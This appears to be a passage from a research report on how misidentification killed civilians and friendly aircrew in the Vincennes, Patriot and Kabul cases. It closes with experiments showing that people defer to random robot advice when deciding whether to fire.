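- 10:24. Rogers turns the firing key. The first missile hits 38 seconds later. All 290 people on board die.

The ship had called the aircraft repeatedly on two distress frequencies, one military and one civil. Fogarty's team thought the pilots were probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the civil one. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant.

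The crew's account differed from the Aegis tapes on almost every point that mattered:

| | Aegis data | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude at firing | Above 12,000 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Path | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, 3 to 4 miles off the centre line | Turning off its route into an attack position |

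The US government at first repeated the crew's version. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that the plane was outside its corridor and diving at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### What Aegis displayed and what it hid

Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so the common story that it identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew overrode it is wrong. Its radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one. Aegis displayed a symbol with a course, speed, altitude and transponder code. The only identities in the system were those people had entered, first "unknown assumed enemy" and then "F-14".

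The myth probably comes from the transponder, a device that answers radio queries with a code. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), a popular retelling, says the plane was transmitting on "the civilian channel". But military aircraft can also use that channel, Mode III, and Iranian military aircraft had used it and had at times flown along civil air routes. A Mode III code was therefore consistent with an airliner but didn't prove that the aircraft was one.

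The system's data fitted an airliner on a normal climb much better than a fighter diving to attack, and Fogarty concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied on that data alone. Crowe, reviewing Fogarty's report, doubted that this would have mattered, because even without the F-14 label Rogers would have faced an unidentified aircraft that came from a military airfield, flew straight at him and did not answer. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought that the report of a descent may have been pivotal. The timing supports Crist's view, since Rogers had held fire at 20 miles and decided to shoot within about 30 seconds of first hearing that the aircraft was descending. But the aircraft was also nearing the distance at which the ship's defences became less effective, so the report of a descent may not have been what prompted him to fire.

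The layout of the displays made both major errors easier.

The altitude was hard to follow. The commanders sat in front of four large screens that showed a map of the battle but could not display altitude. That figure appeared only on a small read-out at each console, among other numbers. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read the figure, wait and read it again. Rogers did not normally use his read-out, and his screen was set to follow the gunboats.

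The military code was a real signal that probably came from another aircraft. The identification supervisor had a separate transponder display, which received signals from one area at a time. He selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the reception area stayed over the airport because the operator had to move it by hand. The weather that morning carried radio signals unusually far, so the display could have picked up a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. The main system, which tied each code to a particular aircraft, never recorded the military code for Flight 655.

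A third weakness, the reuse of track numbers, may have played a part. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then changed the number to 4131 when a nearby frigate, USS Sides, reported the same aircraft. Minutes later, a British ship's data link gave the number 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. The tapes show that someone at one console on the Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds, and that the console displayed a speed of 448 knots, close to the 445 that the crew reported for the airliner. Fogarty's team established that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but someone could still have looked up the old number.

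### Scenario fulfilment

Because the tapes and testimony conflicted so badly, Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress becomes convinced of what is happening and then unconsciously distorts new information to fit. It resembles confirmation bias but goes further. Someone with confirmation bias reads "12,000 feet" and explains it away, whereas the coordinator on the Vincennes apparently reported a descent that no instrument showed.

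On this account, the error grew in stages. The crew expected F-14s, so a single stray code was enough to convince them that the aircraft was one. Once it was labeled an F-14 on the screen, they interpreted everything else about it as hostile. Its failure to answer radio calls, which would have been unremarkable for an airliner, now seemed threatening. Finally, the coordinator, who doubted the officer above him and feared that the gun battle would distract everyone, used every gap on the voice circuit to report the aircraft's approach, and was reportedly shouting by the end.

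The diagnosis is plausible but unproven, and the medical team said only that the concept could apply. Fogarty's team also thought the coordinator might have confused the altitude and range figures on his read-out, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. Their memories were unreliable. The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

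The expectation had some basis. In the month before, US ships in the area had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, so crews had learned that the aircraft they challenged were nearly always military. But ten airline flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, and F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from there in the previous week. Based on this traffic alone, a departing aircraft was more likely to be an airliner. The gun battle raised the odds of a fighter, however, because Iranian fighters had taken off during a battle with US ships in April.

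The crew of the Sides, 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Two of them thought it was a pilgrim flight and said they had reported this, though their senior officer did not remember hearing it. Their captain judged it no threat, partly because it was not heading for his ship and partly because he doubted that an F-14 could do much to a ship. So an officer could hear the label "F-14" and still discount the danger, though this captain was neither in a gun battle nor in the airliner's path.

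### Did the crew distrust Aegis?

Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* summed up the leaked findings in its title. The investigation does not describe algorithm aversion, because nobody in its account saw the machine's output and rejected it. Aegis made no recommendation that the crew could refuse. Rogers's chief adviser on air threats did not look at the read-out directly in front of him before passing on a false report that the aircraft was descending. He trusted the colleagues who told him, whom he knew to be reliable, and later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

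The first mistake looks like reliance on a machine, because the supervisor saw a code on a display and assumed that it belonged to the aircraft he had selected. An interface that moved the listening area along with the aircraft's symbol would probably have prevented this, whatever his state of mind. Fogarty recommended that change, as well as an option to show altitude on the large screens.

Orders and organisation explain why nobody caught the errors. The standing order labelled every departing airliner an "unknown assumed enemy", which gave the crew no information about the aircraft and sounded like a warning. Crist ordered a correction. Rogers had made his best air defence officer an adviser, a role that also required him to report both battles to headquarters by radio, and an inexperienced officer took over the ship's own air defence. On the tapes, a missile operator pressed a button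 more than twenty times to request a guidance radar while the inexperienced officer kept pressing the wrong keys to authorise the attack. He found the right one only after Rogers had turned the firing key. He was in no position to tell the captain that the aircraft was climbing.

Training had not prepared the crew for airliners either. In their main exercise before going to the Gulf, they had picked out 17 attacking aircraft from other traffic, but mostly by using an encrypted military transponder mode that airliners do not carry. They had also missed two exercises designed for the Gulf because the ship deployed early. Fogarty proposed that future exercises include drones flying like airliners.

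Individual bias probably best explains the crew's mistaken belief that the airliner was descending, but it explains less about its misidentification as an F-14 and very little about the missing check. The inquiry blamed no one on the ship for negligence and said Iran shared responsibility. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Navy disciplined nobody but planned to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

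### The Tornado, March 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. During the invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, though a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

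A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, when a Patriot battery destroyed it. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes how:

1. The Tornado began its descent from about 18,000 feet. Patriot's computer classified objects largely by how they flew, and the descent matched its criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Programmers had based those criteria on the many such missiles that exist worldwide, which made them very broad.
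2. The battery queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer. The encrypted transponder had probably lost power in a way that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could also have tried a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes.
3. The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

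The missile killed the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its flight path was changing. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but included little on threats specific to Iraq or on how to recognise a false alarm.

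The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a radio relay with another battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic. The British board thought such a picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working.

The US and British governments stressed different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)* reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures. The British board listed eight contributory factors, most of them on the Patriot side, and Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more convincing because the transponder failure was foreseeable. The Defense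 Science Board found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many earlier exercises. When friendly aircraft often fail to respond, a missing response is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. The Vincennes crew had made a similar mistake when they took an airliner's silence as a sign of hostility.

### The F/A-18, April 2003

On 2 April 2003, two Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the most detailed account of how it happened. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of the crews' vigilance after the shootdowns.

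Patriot has two modes: semi-automatic, in which it fires only when an operator authorises it, and automatic, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before each launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Then electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode, and because the false target was on the screen, the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush.

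An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and attributed it to hindsight.

### Did the Patriot crews trust the machine too much?

Automation bias fits the Tornado case fairly well. The Patriot crew acted on a wrong classification that deserved little trust. The Defense Science Board's public summary mentions no real attack by an anti-radiation missile during the campaign. But the crew had few ways to discover the error. The volunteers in the 1999 flight experiment obeyed false prompts with accurate gauges in front of them, while the Patriot crew received no transponder signal from the Tornado and had a poor radio link and only one minute to act. The crew also did what the Army had taught them. A more sceptical operator might have waited, but that would have risked the lives of the battery's soldiers if the missile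 had been real.

The F/A-18 case fits automation bias much less well. Commanders already distrusted the automatic mode, so they had put the launchers on standby. The director accepted the false track as a possible threat, but he did not decide to attack it. White died because one order could both prepare the launchers and fire them, and nothing reminded the director of that. This was mainly a failure of design and procedure, and a warier person could have given the same order.

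Hawley blames the Army as an institution for trusting the system too much. Patriot's automatic mode used logic adapted from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. At lower altitudes, among friendly and civil aircraft, the same logic was "brittle", meaning it handled ambiguous cases badly. Units were initially told not to use the automatic mode. Then Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 made the Army complacent, and Hawley's warnings in 1992 changed nothing. He had been arguing this for a decade before the shootdowns, so his account partly vindicates him. But the Defense Science Board separately reached a similar view of Patriot's largely automatic operation and of crews trained to trust the software.

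The board reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and that Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles that Patriot had to engage. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft. That was only about one per 20,000 sorties, but it was 18 percent of the 11 targets Patriot attacked. As in the earlier example of civilian vehicles, this is a base-rate effect, because friendly sorties so outnumbered missiles that even a rare error made up a large share of the attacks.

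### Why these deaths matter for civilians

The two Patriot shootdowns killed three military aircrew and no civilians. They still bear on civilian deaths because both aircraft were misidentified, which could also happen to an airliner. An airliner has no encrypted military transponder, so it cannot send the reply that would have saved the Tornado. The battery's crew must identify it from its ordinary transponder code, its flight path and what they know of the traffic overhead. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, therefore examines the Patriot cases alongside Flight 655 and two other airliner shootdowns, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner over Iran in 2020.

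A wrong label can also remove a protection, as it did for the family home listed as a headquarters. Patriot crews had no orders to shoot at aircraft, but that did not protect the Tornado once the computer classified it as a missile.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to match. But Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage. Hawley accepts that ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Waiting for a person to confirm every target will spare some aircraft, but it may let through a missile aimed at a crowded camp or city.

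## The Kabul drone strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021 a US drone fired a missile into the courtyard of a family home in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The US military had mistaken its target, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for an Islamic State bomber. The published accounts mention no software that recommended him as a target, so the case provides a baseline for the mistakes people make without a machine's advice.

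The crew of the Vincennes had seven minutes to judge an approaching aircraft, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one. The team that killed Ahmadi followed his car for eight hours and still misidentified him, so lack of time cannot fully explain such errors.

### Eight hours of surveillance

General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, traced the targeted car's stops on the day of the strike in a press briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport during the US evacuation. In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders received more than 60 reports of further threats, some of them conflicting. The reports repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, and intelligence linked one compound in the city to Islamic State planners. Up to six Reaper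 drones watched that compound. When a white Corolla stopped there, the strike cell, the team in Qatar that ran the operation, began to follow it.

The innocent explanations in the table come mostly from two commentaries: Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, by a former US official, and Verdict's *A Tragic Mistake* (2021).

| Local time | What the drones showed | How the strike cell read it | Innocent explanation |
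|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 am | A white Corolla stops at the suspect compound, and a man there hands over a bag | The attackers' car, and a computer bag like the one used in the airport bombing | Ahmadi's boss gave him a laptop bag, and the Corolla is Afghanistan's most common car |
| 9:35 am | Three men enter a second compound | The cell did not know whose building it was | The office of Nutrition and Education International, the US aid group that employed Ahmadi |
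| 11:19 am | The men unload bags and jugs | A match for a new report that an Islamic State cell leader was dropping off supplies | Staff carrying things at their own office |
| 2:00–3:47 pm | Men load containers into the boot | Explosives | Jugs of water for Ahmadi's home, because his neighbourhood had a shortage |
| 4:51 pm | The car backs into a courtyard 3 km from the airport, and a man walks up to it | A bomb within easy reach of the airport, and a co-conspirator | Ahmadi had come home, and his cousin met him |

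Between these stops the car picked up and dropped off passengers and waited for over an hour at an office building, as a shared car might on a working day. Hathaway and Khan, citing the military's own investigation, report that the watchers also took it as a sign of a plot when someone loaded a package "gingerly", when the car stopped at a Taliban checkpoint and when a gate closed behind it.

None of these sights was strong evidence, because aid workers carry bags and jugs too. Suppose the car had a 10 percent chance of belonging to the attackers when the surveillance began. If an innocent driver was as likely as a bomber to do each of the five things in the table, eight hours of watching should have left the chance at 10 percent. But if the cell judged each one twice as likely to come from a bomber, the odds doubled five times, from 1:9 to 32:9, which is a chance of 78 percent. Longer surveillance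 makes this mistake worse, because it gives people more ordinary events to misread.

The observations also depended on one another. The jugs looked like explosives only because the car was already under suspicion, and interpreting them that way then increased the suspicion.

McKenzie told reporters that this "was not a rushed strike", but he also spoke of "extreme time pressure". Both statements can be true, because drones followed Ahmadi's car for eight hours, but analysts usually study a person's habits, or "pattern of life", for days. A week of surveillance would probably have shown Ahmadi going to the same office again and again.

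The mistake seems to have begun with the first compound. McKenzie insisted that it was "very definitely" associated with Islamic State because rockets were fired from there at the airport the next day, though later in the same briefing he put the launch site only "near" it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who led the main review, thought the intelligence was probably sound but had been wrongly tied to that house and that car. Said's version is more convincing because the man who came out with the bag was reportedly Ahmadi's boss.

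### The last two minutes

The strike cell fired when it did because the car was standing still, and set the Hellfire missile to explode inside the car to limit harm to others. The cell believed two adults were present, Ahmadi and the man beside the car. The missile hit at 4:53 pm.

CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that investigators who later studied the video found a child in the compound two minutes before launch, whom nobody had noticed at the time. Said told the *New York Times* that the video showed two children and four adults nine seconds before launch, so the cell had also missed two adults. He considered this an easy mistake and said the child was "100 percent not obvious" to anyone not looking for one. The former official who wrote for Just Security asks why, after two decades of such strikes, the cell had no trained person looking.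 The objection is fair because, on Said's own account, someone who searched the video for children could have found one.

According to press reports that Just Security cites, CIA analysts watching the house had seen signs of children, but they sat apart from the strike cell, and their warning did not reach the drone's operators in time. According to Verdict, the warning was seconds late.

According to CIVIC (2021), a group that campaigns for the protection of civilians in war, the strike killed Ahmadi, three of his children (Zamir, 20, Faisal, 16, and Farzad, 10) and his cousin Naser, 30. The other children killed were Arwin, Benyamin, Hayat (aged two), Malika and Somaya.

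The cell kept misreading events after the strike. The fireball was larger than the missile alone should have caused, and the cell reported a secondary explosion, which seemed to prove that the car had carried a bomb. A propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause. Civilian experts pointed out to reporters that nearby trees had kept some of their leaves and that the surrounding structures were intact. The task force that mistook a cotton gin for an explosives factory in Syria had made the same error five years earlier.

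The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* describes 66 pages of Central Command's internal investigation, which the *New York Times* obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. One witness learned of possible civilian casualties about 20 minutes after the strike, and within three hours analysts believed that three children had died. Publicly, a Central Command spokesman said on the day of the strike that there were "no indications" of civilian casualties. Three days later General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous".

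McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the *New York Times* identified Ahmadi. *US drone strike mistakenly targeted Afghan aid worker, investigation finds*, in the *Irish Times*, summarises the *New York Times* investigation, which used security-camera footage of Ahmadi's movements.

### The inspector general's review

Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had taken part in the strike, and reconstructed the day without relying on earlier inquiries. The Pentagon kept the full report secret. The public has Said's press briefing and a one-page summary, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) ("CIVCAS" means civilian casualties). A second official evaluation, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022), is also classified.

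Said blamed "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The bias affected how the cell interpreted Ahmadi's behaviour, and Said thought it also explained the false report of a secondary explosion.

The teams supporting the cell could add context only by typing into a secure chat. The cell also did not tell others it was about to fire. If it had, Said told reporters, people with more information might have delayed the strike for a few minutes while the cell checked the area again.

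Said found no violation of law, including the law of war. The people involved sincerely believed that they were stopping an imminent attack, and he judged their use of the rules of engagement understandable given what they knew. Those rules reportedly required "reasonable certainty" about the target and the absence of civilians, rather than the "near certainty" required for many other US strikes. His finding follows the legal approach described earlier, under which an honest mistake can be lawful if it was reasonable at the time. Outsiders cannot check whether this mistake was reasonable, because the intelligence needed to judge that is secret.

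He made three recommendations:

- Add a procedure to reduce confirmation bias. He suggested a "red team", people whose task is to argue against the prevailing view.
- Share more information during an operation, both within the strike cell and with its supporting teams.
- Review how crews check for civilians before they fire.

Said meant these only for urgent, defensive strikes in cities, and he called the case "very unique". He left any discipline to the chain of command, and the Pentagon later said it would punish no one, as Common Dreams reports. Amnesty International USA, in *U.S. Military Denies Misconduct Involved in Kabul Drone Strike* (2021), replied that an admission of mistakes was "insufficient" and that the problems were long-standing.

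Critics have reason to object that nobody was held accountable for the ten deaths, but it is less clear that punishment would have made the next strike safer. After a US gunship killed 42 people at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the military disciplined 16 service members. One cause of that attack was that the aircrew did not have, or did not properly use, the no-strike list that included the hospital. Six years later, the Kabul strike cell did not know it was watching an aid office. Hathaway argues that expanding individual criminal liability will not remove errors caused by faulty systems, and instead favors strengthening states' legal duty to correct those systems.

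### How typical the case is

Larry Lewis of CNA disputes the claim that the strike was unique. In *Hidden Negligence*, published by Just Security, he draws on about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm he has analysed since 2007 and repeats the finding that misidentification caused half of the incidents in Afghanistan. Examples in CNA (2018) include troops who mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a helicopter crew that fired on a convoy of women and children because it believed it was preventing an attack.

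CNA (2024) sorts the failures behind more than 2,000 cases into four types: breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, cognitive bias and false assumptions, and a failure to explore ways of reducing harm. The Kabul strike clearly involved the first three. The fourth fits less well, because the strike cell chose the missile's setting and the timing of the launch to reduce the risk to bystanders.

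The Pentagon has resisted this diagnosis. Lewis named misidentification as a serious problem in a 2013 report for the Joint Staff. A Joint Staff review in 2018 denied that the problem existed, and Lewis and a colleague added a dissenting footnote. The denial rested largely on interviews with military personnel, which are a poor way to detect this error because people who killed a civilian they took for a fighter may never learn they were wrong.

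Azmat Khan's 2021 review of Pentagon files for the *New York Times* shows how much the answer depends on the method. These are the 1,300 or so assessments from Iraq and Syria mentioned earlier, which Khan obtained by suing the Pentagon. The military had accepted just over 200 as credible, meaning that it thought civilian casualties more likely than not. Khan then compared the files with reporting at the sites of 60 accepted incidents and about three dozen others, where reporters interviewed survivors and checked death certificates and hospital records. Hathaway and Khan give the results:

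| | Cases the military accepted | Sites reporters visited |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification a factor | 4% | 17% |
| Civilians present but undetected | about 20% | 37% |
| Children killed or injured | 27% | 62% |

The military's assessors relied almost entirely on video, and Hathaway and Khan found only one case in these files in which officials visited the site. In more than half of the accepted cases, someone entered the camera's view between a weapon's release and its impact. Video records such deaths well, but they made up only a tenth of the casualties that the military acknowledged. A family inside a house that analysts had labelled a headquarters may never appear on video. The 4 percent figure is therefore probably too low, though the 17 percent figure rests on a much smaller sample.

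Neither study gives the risk that a strike will hit the wrong person. Lewis and Khan both started from incidents in which someone had reported harm to civilians, so their figures are shares of the failures and omit strikes where a similar suspicion proved right. To estimate that risk, researchers would need to take a random sample of all strikes and investigate each one on the ground.

The errors in Kabul were thus common, but a defensive strike during an evacuation, three days after a massacre, is rare. The strike also received unusual scrutiny because Ahmadi died in a capital city full of reporters and security cameras. In the files from Iraq and Syria, just under 12 percent of the accepted cases led to a full investigation, and none led to disciplinary action.

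### What drone video leaves out

Drone crews see a place from above, usually without anyone on the ground to explain it. When Lewis assessed air strikes in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, he found drones ten times more likely to cause civilian harm than manned aircraft. He attributed much of the difference to failures to pass on essential details. Often someone had information that would have stopped the strike, but the person who approved the strike did not receive that information.

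Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, notes that Said thought the lack of high-resolution video played a role in the Kabul strike. A child can look like an object on poor video. Before a strike in Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015, observers saw someone drag an "unknown heavy object" into a building, and a later review concluded that the object was a small person, consistent with a child. After a strike in Manbij, Syria, in July 2016, two men ran from the site with a larger and a smaller object, which analysts later thought might have been a child and an infant.

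Operators also tend to zoom in on the target just before they fire, which removes its surroundings from view. Lewis believes this is how the cell missed Ahmadi's family. Forces in Afghanistan had already addressed the problem, he writes, by having crews zoom out for a last look or having a second aircraft or a person on the ground watch the wider area. But these practices lapsed. In a 2017 strike on a senior figure in Mosul, both available aircraft zoomed in on him, and two civilians died.

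In the files from Iraq and Syria, crews also often judged an area free of civilians after scanning it for only a few seconds. Such a scan cannot reveal people indoors, and in Mosul the coalition and its partners had told residents to shelter at home, so an empty street was weak evidence that the houses were empty.

Better cameras and longer scans would help most with these failures to see people. They would help less with a misreading like the one in Kabul, where the cell saw the jugs on the drone video but misjudged what they held. A sharper picture might not have revealed whether the jugs held water or explosives. Because these are case histories rather than controlled experiments, we cannot use them to separate the effect of the video from the effect of what the viewers had already heard.

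### Which errors a second check could have caught

The failure to see the children was probably the easiest error to catch. One more person with a wide view and no other task might have seen them, and the CIA's analysts apparently did. Software that counts people in the picture, as Lewis and Ilachinski propose, might also have raised an alert. These checks could have helped only if the strike cell had announced that it was about to fire and waited for an answer. Even then, a warning about the children would have protected Ahmadi only temporarily, because the cell would still have taken him for a bomber and could have struck his car later on an emptier road.

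To clear Ahmadi himself, the check had to use information that did not come from the drones, and the best candidate was his office address. Lewis points out that the US government's aid agency funded the organisation, so its location should have been in the systems that the military uses to avoid hitting aid groups. A match would have given the cell a strong reason to doubt its theory by 9:35 a.m., more than seven hours before the strike, though it would not have proved him innocent, since a bomber could have a job or borrow an office.

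A red team with only the same video and reports would have had a harder task. It could have pointed out that white Corollas are common in Kabul and that people carry water where the supply is poor. That might have lowered the cell's confidence, but it would not have shown what was in the boot. With the car 3 km from the airport and an attack expected, a commander might still have fired. If the car had held a bomb, waiting could have led to deaths at the airport gates.

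The false claim of a secondary explosion was easy to check, since outside experts rejected it within days using pictures of the scene. An early correction would have come too late to save anyone in the courtyard, but it would have spared the family weeks in which officials linked Ahmadi to Islamic State.

A reviewer who gives a second opinion also needs the power to stop a strike. In March 2016 the coalition planned to bomb a suspected chemical weapons plant in a residential part of West Mosul. Surveillance video showed ten children playing nearby, and the planners decided the children were only passing through. One participant in the review meeting disagreed, because local customs about where children may play suggested that they lived at or near the site. The strike went ahead at night, and *New York Times* reporters later found it had killed 21 civilians from one family.

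## Experiments with volunteers and cadets who identify targets

The strike cell in Kabul had no targeting software, so the case cannot show what a machine's advice would have changed. Experimenters can test this more directly by recording a person's judgement, giving advice that may contradict it, and seeing whether the person changes their mind. In three experiments on target identification, members of the public often gave up correct answers when a machine's advice contradicted them, and military cadets did so much less often. In all three, however, the advice was right only about half the time, so the results show how people respond to useless advice, and only indirectly how they would respond to good advice.

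### A robot that gives random advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 university students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. Each person judged twelve sites, and each judgement went like this:

1. Eight grey aerial pictures of buildings flashed up for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a tick, which meant enemies, and four a tilde, which meant civilians.
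2. One of the pictures came back without its symbol. The participant chose "enemy" or "civilian" from memory and rated their own confidence.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed. It had introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible. In fact it processed nothing, and it disagreed in half of the trials whatever the participant had answered.
4. The participant chose again, heard the robot's reaction and decided whether to fire a missile.

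Before the task, the researchers showed participants images of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so always holding fire was not a safe choice. Participants did not learn during the task whether their answers were right.

| | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
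| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Missile decision went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed also became more confident, by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although the robot's agreement carried no information. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) warns that a misleading AI can leave operators confidently wrong in this way and can lead several operators into the same error. In a targeting cell, that false confidence could discourage someone from asking for another look at the target.

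### How much of the fall the formula explains

*Study* (2024), a UC Merced press release, reports that accuracy fell from about 70 percent for first choices to about 50 percent for final choices. That drop applies only to the trials in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, almost everyone kept their answer and accuracy hardly changed. Over all twelve trials, the students' accuracy must have fallen from 72 to about 63 percent, a loss of nine points instead of eighteen.

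The accuracy formula from earlier in this report, *h* + *s*(*m* − *h*), needs the same care. Over all trials the robot was right half the time, so *m* is 0.5. But in the trials where it disagreed, it was right exactly when the student had been wrong, which was 27.9 percent of the time. For those trials, blind switching would give

0.721 + 0.583 × (0.279 − 0.721) = 0.463

The students scored 53.8 percent, about seven points better than this, so they were not switching blindly. They switched in 58.3 of every 100 disagreements. If their first answers were as accurate in these trials as overall, the published percentages imply a net loss of 18.3 correct answers, with about 38 switches changing a correct answer to a wrong one and 20 doing the reverse. By this estimate, the students followed the robot in 72 percent of the cases where it happened to be right and in 53 percent of those where it was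 wrong.

The robot's advice could not have helped the students tell these cases apart, so they probably relied on their own sense of how well they remembered what they had seen. Students who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence in it at 66 points on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

The online results are harder to explain. If these volunteers had switched without regard to whether the advice was right, they would have scored 44.8 percent, but they scored 41.3. The same arithmetic implies that they followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice, about 70 percent of the time compared with 62. Yet the paper's statistical model indicates that they switched more often when their first answer was wrong, as the students did. The two results are consistent only if the volunteers' first answers were unusually accurate in the trials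 where the robot disagreed. There is no obvious reason for this, so the evidence that people switched selectively is stronger for the students.

Deferring to the robot hurt the students' accuracy because its advice was worthless. If the robot had been right 95 percent of the time, with errors independent of theirs, and they had followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the experiment, their accuracy would have risen from 72 to about 89 percent.

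### Was it unreasonable to follow the robot?

Holbrook's participants showed automation bias, since random advice warrants no reliance, but they had no way to know the advice was random. They had only a fading memory to check it against, whereas the volunteers in the 1999 flight experiment had accurate gauges in front of them when they obeyed a false prompt.

Participants also believed the robot was better at the task than they were. The online volunteers rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and those who thought it more capable deferred to it more often. Given that belief, switching to the robot's answer was often reasonable. Someone who is right 72 percent of the time and thinks the robot is right 80 percent of the time should expect the robot to be right in about 61 percent of their disagreements.

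Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time. But that rate would have been hard to tell apart from ordinary disagreement. Two independent observers who are each right 72 percent of the time disagree on about 40 percent of cases, or roughly five sites in twelve, and the robot disagreed on six.

Participants were unjustified in initially assuming that the robot was good at the task, because they had seen no evidence of its skill and had been told it could be wrong. A soldier who receives new software without an accuracy figure is in much the same position. Nobody saw the robot fail, so the experiment does not show how quickly people would lose trust in it if they did.

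Participants were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse. In the paper's model, those who had first answered "enemy" had slightly more than twice the odds of reversing their missile decision. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people may resist bad advice to attack more than bad advice to hold fire. If so, the fall in accuracy overstates the added danger to civilians, because sparing an enemy and killing a civilian count as equal errors.

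### Did a humanlike robot make it worse?

Half of the students sat near a life-sized humanoid robot with a moving face and arms, and the other half saw the same robot projected on a screen. The two groups switched at similar rates.

In an online experiment, Holbrook and colleagues compared three virtual robots. People reversed their identification in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a humanoid, 68.9 percent with a box-like machine that talked the same way, and 65.1 percent with the same box when it gave its verdicts as text, the version closest to a real targeting screen. Conversation seems to have affected reversals more than a face did, but both effects were small.

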